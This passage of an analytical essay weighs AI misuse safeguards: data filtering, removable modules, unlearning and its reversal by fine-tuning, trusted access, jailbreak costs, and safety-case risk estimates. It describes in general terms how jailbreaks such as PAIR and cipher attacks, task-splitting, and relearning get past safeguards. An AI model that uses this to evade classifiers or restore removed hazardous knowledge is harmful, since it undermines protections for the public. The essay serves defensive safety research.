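Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance. Three short runs on one pair of models can't establish that, and the results varied widely between runs. Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing all information about a subject doesn't guarantee slow relearning, by constructing a model that has no such information but learns the subject in a single step. That model is contrived, like the one in the time-lock proof. But their experiment does show that resisting one attack for 10,000 steps doesn't mean a model will resist every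 attack for that long. It doesn't show that the filtered models already had the knowledge, which is the usual problem with refusal training.

### Finer filters and larger models

Anthropic's test produced a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a trained classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on ordinary subjects did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment couldn't show much more than this, and Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

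They also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at sorting machine-written examples into harmful and harmless. But when they used it to double-check documents the trained classifier had flagged, filtering slightly raised the model's harmful knowledge instead of lowering it. Real documents are probably less clear-cut than the examples.

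Filtering whole documents is crude because a dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless article. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a related subject.

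The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by interrupting normal training with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did.

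In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging, but they measured the trend by how well the models predicted medical text. The models were also too small to infer many facts they had never read, which a frontier model might be able to do.

Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI says it removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. But outsiders can rarely judge how well such filters work. Stella Biderman, who helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* project, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build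 bioweapons* (2025) that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be switched off

A model trained on filtered data lacks the dangerous knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. To serve those researchers too, a developer would have to train a second model on the full data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train one model on all the data while steering knowledge of a chosen subject into a reserved group of parameters. Setting those parameters to zero removes most of that knowledge and leaves the rest of the model largely intact.

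In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training could change only the reserved parameters. When it read certain articles labelled as something else, those parameters were switched off, so the model learned to work without them. Reaching the same general performance took about 5% more computation than ordinary training.

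After removal, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to match an unfiltered model, the same number as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model that learned biology normally and then had it removed by a standard method needed only 50 steps.

This approach is also more robust to labelling mistakes, which are common. When the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A stricter setting would flag less harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

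Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when labelling misses some documents by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. Once the parameters reserved for Spanish had specialised in it, they also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish text.

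*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The provider can switch on any combination, so a virologist could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. One training run produced all five versions of the model, whereas filtering would have taken five runs. The method performed about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters.

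The evidence for robustness is weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, because the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text for fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through. They measured how well the model predicts text on each subject, which is only a rough guide to what it can do.

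### Unlearning and its failures

Most models already have the dangerous knowledge, and training a new one is expensive. *Unlearning* methods are meant to remove the knowledge through further training. A well-known one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it processes hazardous text and to keep its usual activations for other text. In the Wikipedia experiment, 50 steps of fine-tuning reversed RMU.

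Fast relearning doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was still there, since the model might have learned it again from the new text. Other tests rule this out. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on hazardous biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which the biology text is very unlikely to have taught. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to four bits per parameter. Compression adds no facts to a model, so any that come back must have been there already.

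*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B after attempts at unlearning. The versions treated with the unlearning method RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after modest retraining. Some versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, and an evaluation that measured only relearning would have ranked them as the most secure.

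Some methods presented as unlearning mostly teach refusal. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that cut a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91%. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it still had nearly all of the knowledge.

Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that an addition to existing methods leaves less knowledge recoverable, even when the models compared seemed to retain equally little knowledge before the attack. But none of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning on related text.

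That failure matters most for open-weight models. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can let customers fine-tune the model through its service, then repeat the unlearning step before they use it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that this reduced hazardous knowledge even in models fine-tuned directly on the forbidden material. The knowledge may still be in the parameters, but customers can change them only through the company.

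### Selling the capability only to vetted users

In cybersecurity, the leading companies have mostly chosen to restrict who can use the capability. OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely, so it gave selected partners access for defensive work.

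Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI wanted to reach many more defenders. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for their teams, and users who provide more evidence that they are defenders can reach higher tiers. In April the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the same arrangement for the next model, including a more permissive cyber version.

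These programmes can withhold a capability by restricting access to the model or by restricting its outputs. In April, outsiders had no legitimate way to send requests to Mythos Preview. To jailbreak it or ask it for harmless pieces of an attack, they would have had to steal access or get help from somebody who had it. Claude Fable 5 shares its parameters with the restricted Mythos 5, but anyone can send it requests, and only output-level safeguards keep users from its full capability.

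Sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 limits the damage, but only for requests the classifiers catch. A user whose question goes to Opus 4.8 can't get an answer beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, however well they word the prompt. But if an attacker splits a task into pieces that look harmless, each piece still goes to Fable 5.

Removable modules could close part of this gap. If Fable 5 ran with its cybersecurity module switched off, no classifier would have to decide which model should answer, and a jailbreak would not switch the module on. Roland and colleagues propose this use but have not tried it on a frontier model. The approach would also work only if the dangerous ability were contained in the module.

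### Facts and skills

Removing a capability can also fail, because a user may be able to rebuild it from knowledge the model still has. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a developer wants a model that can't discuss tigers and removes everything it knows about them. The model must still know about cats, size and stripes to answer other questions, such as what a zebra looks like. A user can then describe a big, striped cat under an invented name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

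This is the mosaic argument, except that the model combines some of the pieces itself. It applies even if the training data is filtered perfectly, since a model that has never read about tigers can still understand a description of one in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who remove knowledge will still need to filter prompts and outputs.

The example makes rebuilding look easier than it often is, because its tiger is fully specified by a definition. Even with all the general facts about baking, a model can't deduce how much salt a particular bakery puts in its bread, because the baker could have chosen another amount. Much scientific knowledge is like this. A model may narrow down the possibilities, but somebody has to do the experiment or find the paper. Removal should work best for facts like these, if they are hard to find elsewhere.

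Other dangerous abilities depend more on general skill than on specific knowledge. A model can find a flaw in software without having read about that flaw before, because the code is in front of it. It needs to understand what the code does and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. Repairing code takes the same skill, as the episode that led to the recall of Fable 5 illustrated, so the developer can't remove it and still have a good programming assistant.

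Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers about cybersecurity, and removing it made the model worse at predicting such papers. This is evidence about the model's specialist knowledge, but not much evidence about whether it could still find a flaw by reading code. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap.

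Two other research groups found that removing toxic and other harmful text from training data sometimes made models less robust to certain attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. If they are right, a skill that draws on most of the training data should also be hard to filter out.

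Few real domains depend only on specific facts or only on general skill. A biological attack would require specific facts, but also general biology, planning and practical skill. In experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues, answers about harmless chemistry made an open-weight model noticeably better at forbidden chemistry tasks, so some of what it lacked was general. Filtering out the forbidden facts would not have prevented that improvement. Still, biology seems a much better candidate for removal than cybersecurity, because it has a larger number of essential facts that few honest users need.

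### Search tools

A model that can search the web may look up the facts its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it probably gives little uplift, because the attacker could use the same search engine. This argument is convincing for an attacker who knows what to search for and can understand the results. A novice may be able to do neither, and the test with abstracts showed that a filtered model can use a passage it could not have written.

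The same weakness could be useful to a provider that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the dangerous facts and keeping them in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. The provider could then revoke someone's access by changing a setting. However, it can't control what an attacker types into the prompt.

### Costs to science and defence

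Removing dangerous knowledge can also deprive honest scientists of valuable knowledge, because the two are closely related. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing model. Removing those parts preserved the model's general ability but reduced its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The unlearning method RMU did the same damage to those subjects when it removed a similar amount of hazardous knowledge.

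People who work in those subjects may also find a model's ignorance harder to deal with than a refusal. A toxicologist whose request is refused knows to look elsewhere, but a filtered model may instead give a fluent answer that is wrong. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model was about a tenth as likely as their unfiltered model to answer common health questions correctly. A developer could reduce this risk by training the model to refuse questions about the missing subjects, which the token-filtered models learned to do better than unfiltered ones.

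A company can retrain a classifier within weeks if it blocks too much, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, but it can correct a pretraining filter only by teaching the model the missing subject later or training a new model. A company that filters pretraining data also has to decide what is dangerous before it knows what the finished model will be able to do.

Trusted access preserves the model's scientific knowledge but makes it available to fewer people. With 40 partners, Anthropic could know each one well, but the maintainers of small software projects had to wait. OpenAI's tiers reach more defenders but need a reliable way to check many more applicants, and somebody could steal or misuse any approved account. People without trusted access get false positives and weaker answers.

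### When another model has the same capability

Like refusal training, removal and restricted access achieve little if a comparable open-weight model has the same dangerous knowledge. Even a weaker open-weight model can help an attacker, who could copy facts from it into the prompt of a more capable filtered model.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Until open-weight models catch up, withholding a model such as Mythos Preview can keep a new capability from most attackers and give defenders time to prepare. After that, the restriction achieves less each month, and a provider that keeps it denies its own customers a capability they could download elsewhere.

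Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does the most good when developers of open-weight models adopt it. They can't monitor users, update a classifier on other people's computers or take the model back, and filtering is one of the few safeguards that stays with every copy. Current evidence favours filtering specialised biological knowledge out of these models, since relatively few users need it. In closed models, filtering can limit what users can get from a successful jailbreak. In cybersecurity, the dangerous skills are also the useful ones, so developers can remove little without making the model less useful. Restricting access to the strongest models is more promising there, as long as nobody releases an equally capable one.

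## Do safeguards that can be beaten still reduce harm?

For much of what a public model can do, developers can neither remove the capability nor vet every customer, which leaves safeguards that somebody will eventually beat. Such safeguards can still meet claim (c), that there is less harm with them than without them. The usual case for this is an argument about effort:

1. Would-be attackers differ in skill, money and patience.
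2. Each increase in the cost of a bypass therefore makes some of them give up.
3. Those who persist usually fail many times first, and every failure gives the provider a chance to notice them.
4. Those who succeed do so later, which gives other people time to build defences.

By this argument, a safeguard that sometimes fails can still reduce harm. This holds only if some attackers have enough resources to succeed without the safeguard but not enough to beat it, and if it stays that hard to beat.

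### A thousand would-be attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if doing so cost them little enough. The table groups them by the most each would spend on getting past the safeguards, including the value of their time.

| Group | People | Most each would spend | Bypass costs $50 | Bypass costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle or curious | 600 | $20 | 0 continue | 0 continue |
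| Petty criminals | 250 | $500 | 250 continue | 0 continue |
| Skilled criminals | 100 | $5,000 | 100 continue | 0 continue |
| Organised gangs | 40 | $25,000 | 40 continue | 40 continue |
| State-backed hackers | 10 | $1 million | 10 continue | 10 continue |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **400 continue** | **50 continue** |

Even the weak safeguard stops 600 people. Raising the cost to $15,000 stops another 350, or 88% of those left. The two prices are close to FAR.AI's estimates for random search on the weakest and strongest models it tested, though the higher estimate was only a lower bound.

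Raising the cost from $6,000 to $15,000 would stop no one in the example, because none of the attackers has a budget between those amounts. So a provider that doubles the work of jailbreaking its model can't tell how much harm it has prevented unless it knows something about the attackers.

Detection further reduces the number of attackers who succeed. If a bypass takes 50 failed attempts, and each one carries a 2% chance that the provider permanently stops the attacker, only 36% complete the bypass. That would leave 18 of the 50 attackers. But permanence is a strong assumption without identity checks, since a banned attacker can open another account, and then the ban only adds to the effort required.

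### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

Real providers don't know attackers' budgets, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how one might still estimate the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a particular setting. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

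The developer first has experts write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Paid testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how much time each tester spends evading the safeguards per request answered. Testers may send the assistant anything, so an answer pieced together from harmless questions should also count.

Bans need to be tested separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would find fewer jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, but tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

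The next step is to turn time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Safeguards change only p(t). A novice who would have reached a 10% chance of success after some period of work now needs that period plus the time spent on evasion.

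Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 days with an unguarded assistant gives a novice a 10% chance of success, that less time gives no chance, and that more time doesn't help. If half of all novices would work that long, 5% of attempts succeed. Safeguards that take 60 days to evade raise the time needed to 80 days. If only one novice in 20 would work that long, 0.5% of attempts succeed. To measure what the assistant adds, the developer also has to subtract the success rate novices would have without it. If that rate is 0.3%, the assistant adds 4.7 percentage points without safeguards and 0.2 with them.

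The least certain input is how long people will persist, which Clymer and colleagues would estimate by surveying experts. If one novice in five would work for 80 days, the guarded assistant adds 1.7 points, more than eight times the earlier estimate, even though the testers' results are the same.

The safety case also covers a sudden failure of the safeguards. In a simulation with example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices still have a long project ahead of them. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would keep the risk below that threshold.

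Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It suits long projects that need many answers, but not harms that take only a few requests or happen within days, because the developer would have no time to react. It also leaves out skilled and well-funded attackers.

### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

A bypass can also cost an attacker some of the model's ability. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined this loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

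jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Dangerous answers are hard to grade, so researchers made models refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by about 91%, while some other methods barely reduced accuracy. How often a method got an answer did not predict how good the answers were.

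They also tested the own safety training of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording sums to be about bombs or drugs. To check that strange wording alone wasn't causing the errors, they compared the results with sums about unicorns and potions. Jailbreaks cut the model's accuracy by up to 26%.

Larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones, which suggested that the tax might persist as models improved, but newer evidence suggests that it shrinks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions that were mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

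Part of the difference between the two studies may come from their methods. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. Nineteen of their jailbreaks use ciphers, which weaker models often can't decode.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly need recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. But an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces performance least. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK institute's automated attack, lowered Opus 4.6's performance on the multiple-choice questions by about 2%. In a test on another Claude model, the versions of this attack that best evaded the classifier did not lead to worse answers than the others.

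Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to make safety cases that rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's performance. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker would lose more performance by using the weaker model.

### What happens when the price falls

The worked example assumed that every attacker had to pay $15,000. If a second company offers an equally useful model that costs $300 to jailbreak, all 400 people who could afford the $50 bypass can afford this one too, and the first company's safeguards prevent nothing. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier model that attackers can reach.

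Even so, people who try several models leave a record of failed attempts with each company, and the 350 people kept out of the first model get less help if the second is less capable. But a company with strong safeguards may prevent more harm by helping a competitor catch up than by improving its own safeguards further. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet its minimum standard.

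The price falls faster if someone publishes a jailbreak. If one of the 50 remaining attackers posts a working one online, the cost for everyone else might drop to $10, and all 1,000 people can use it, including the 600 whom even the weak safeguard had stopped. If the company fixes the problem in two days, the jailbreak hardly helps someone who needs months of advice, but it may be enough for someone who needs a single answer. The imaginary developer in the safety case retrains its safeguards on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

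Automation lowers the price more gradually. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) uses tests in mathematics, science and games to estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if the $15,000 were all spent on AI and nobody improved the safeguards, the bypass would cost about $1,150 after one year and $89 after two. The skilled criminals could afford it after five months and the petty criminals after 16. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the annual fall at five- to tenfold. At the fivefold rate, the skilled criminals could afford the bypass after about eight months and the petty criminals after about 25.

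This calculation is probably too pessimistic. An attacker also needs accounts and skill, which don't get cheaper at the same rate, and must pay whatever the guarded model costs to query. Providers can also use the same cheap AI to find jailbreaks first. But the calculation does show that a fixed safeguard becomes less effective every month, so a provider that reports a high cost to break its safeguard today has to keep testing to know whether that figure still holds.

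The last change in the example is that an open-weight model catches up, so attackers need no bypass and pay only to run the model. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, one run of a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. In the worked example, the same 400 people who continued with the $50 bypass would also continue at a cost of $46.

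### The attackers who remain

A high price mostly stops the least dangerous attackers. In the example, the model might let each petty criminal do one unit of extra harm, each skilled criminal two, each gang member five and each state-backed hacker 50. The total would then be 1,150 units with the $50 bypass and 700 with the $15,000 bypass. The stronger safeguard would stop 88% of the attackers but only 39% of the harm.

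That result depends on how much the model helps the state-backed hackers. They may already have experts and tools. The model might then add only five units of harm per hacker, and the safeguard would cut the total by 64%, from 700 to 250. The 2025 espionage campaign doesn't fit either assumption neatly, since the group gained mainly speed and labour. The objection is a good reason not to judge a safeguard by the number of attackers it stops, but it doesn't show that stopping the other attackers is useless.

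For some harms, a single success is a catastrophe. If each attacker independently had a 1% chance of causing one, cutting the number of attackers from 400 to 50 would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 98% to 39%, which few people would call safe. Making attacks harder is therefore a weaker defence on its own against biological weapons than against fraud, where preventing most cases prevents most of the harm.

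The safeguard also has to prevent more harm than it causes by getting in defenders' way. The stronger safeguard in the example prevented 450 units of harm under the first assumption. Suppose it also denied help to 10,000 defenders, who would have used it to prevent an average of 0.05 units each. The loss would be 500 units, and the safeguard would do more harm than good. At 0.02 units per defender, the loss would be 200 and the safeguard would be worth having. Nobody has measured this burden well, so a developer can't assume it is small. Vetted access reduces it for the defenders who qualify.

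Visible safeguards might also make people careless. A hospital could postpone a security update because its managers have read that AI models refuse to help hackers. Officials could stop monitoring a model because it did well on a test. The safety case reduces this risk somewhat, because the developer must keep testing after release and decide in advance how to respond to bad results. But a precise-looking risk estimate can also create false confidence, especially when much of it rests on experts' guesses about people nobody has interviewed. No one knows how often safeguards make people careless.

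### Safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suspect that people overrate model safeguards partly because it would be convenient if the safeguards worked. Companies could then establish that a model was safe before releasing it, and would be liable only if that guarantee failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a model can lack the context needed to recognise misuse. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. Nothing in the text has to be malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which is not part of the model's input. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. They conclude that defences against misuse must mainly be located outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email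 scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work no matter who or what wrote the email.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) accepts that model safeguards have some use. It says models should refuse to produce content that is harmful however anyone uses it, and that closed models have an advantage because their providers can review accounts after the fact. A reviewer can consider hundreds of requests at once, and sometimes the attack itself, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to any blanket rule and argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it.

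The worked example supports part of each position. A safeguard that cost $15,000 to break stopped 350 people when another company's model was also expensive to break, and none when that model was not, so nobody could establish claim (c) by examining one model. But in the first case the safeguard did stop people, and it did so inside the provider's own system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The safety case uses the same measure when it subtracts the harm that novices would do without the assistant.

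Marginal risk can change quickly. A 2024 assessment reported that open-weight models added little cybersecurity risk, at least by automating the search for flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

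Marginal risk has another weakness when several companies use it at once. Suppose two equally useful models each cost $50 to jailbreak. If only one company raises that cost to $15,000, every attacker switches to the other model. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own weak safeguard adds no risk. But if both companies raised the cost, 350 people would give up. A regulator that assessed each company separately would miss this, which is a good argument for a common minimum standard.

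### How much time safeguards buy

Defences outside the model take time to build. Email filters, for example, took a couple of decades to become fairly good. The UK AI Security Institute argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can provide some of that time. It describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders know about a capability and when malicious users can easily get it.

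The length of this buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

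These figures may understate the delay. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, but only four to six on public ones, which developers can more easily prepare for. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. But nobody can predict from an average when open-weight models will match an unusually large advance, a point the UK institute makes about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

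For cybersecurity, a reasonable estimate is that an open-weight model with the same capability arrives after about half a year, though four to ten months is plausible. In the worked example, petty criminals would otherwise have to wait 16 months before they could afford the bypass, so the open-weight model removes most of that delay. Suppose it arrives after six months. If the safeguard costs $15,000 to bypass, 50 attackers can use the capability for the first five months and 150 in the sixth, when skilled criminals can afford the bypass. If it costs $50, 400 can use the capability throughout. The stronger safeguard therefore prevents five-sixths of the possible misuse in those six months and almost none afterwards, until a more capable model starts the process again.

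The benefit lasts only if defenders use the delay. If they do nothing, the attacks come later but do just as much damage. If they repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 66% are still vulnerable after four months, 53% after six and 35% after ten. In the safety case's formula, repairs and better backups lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. They also help against attackers who never use a model.

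Defenders can also use AI, including open-weight models. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this view overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

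Delay helps most where defenders have a repair ready and only need time to install it. A software company can have AI search its code and send out repairs within weeks, though the Firefox result suggests that it must also deliver them quickly. A hospital with old equipment may need years. Six months is also a short time for measures that would limit a biological attack, such as better ventilation and more vaccine production capacity.
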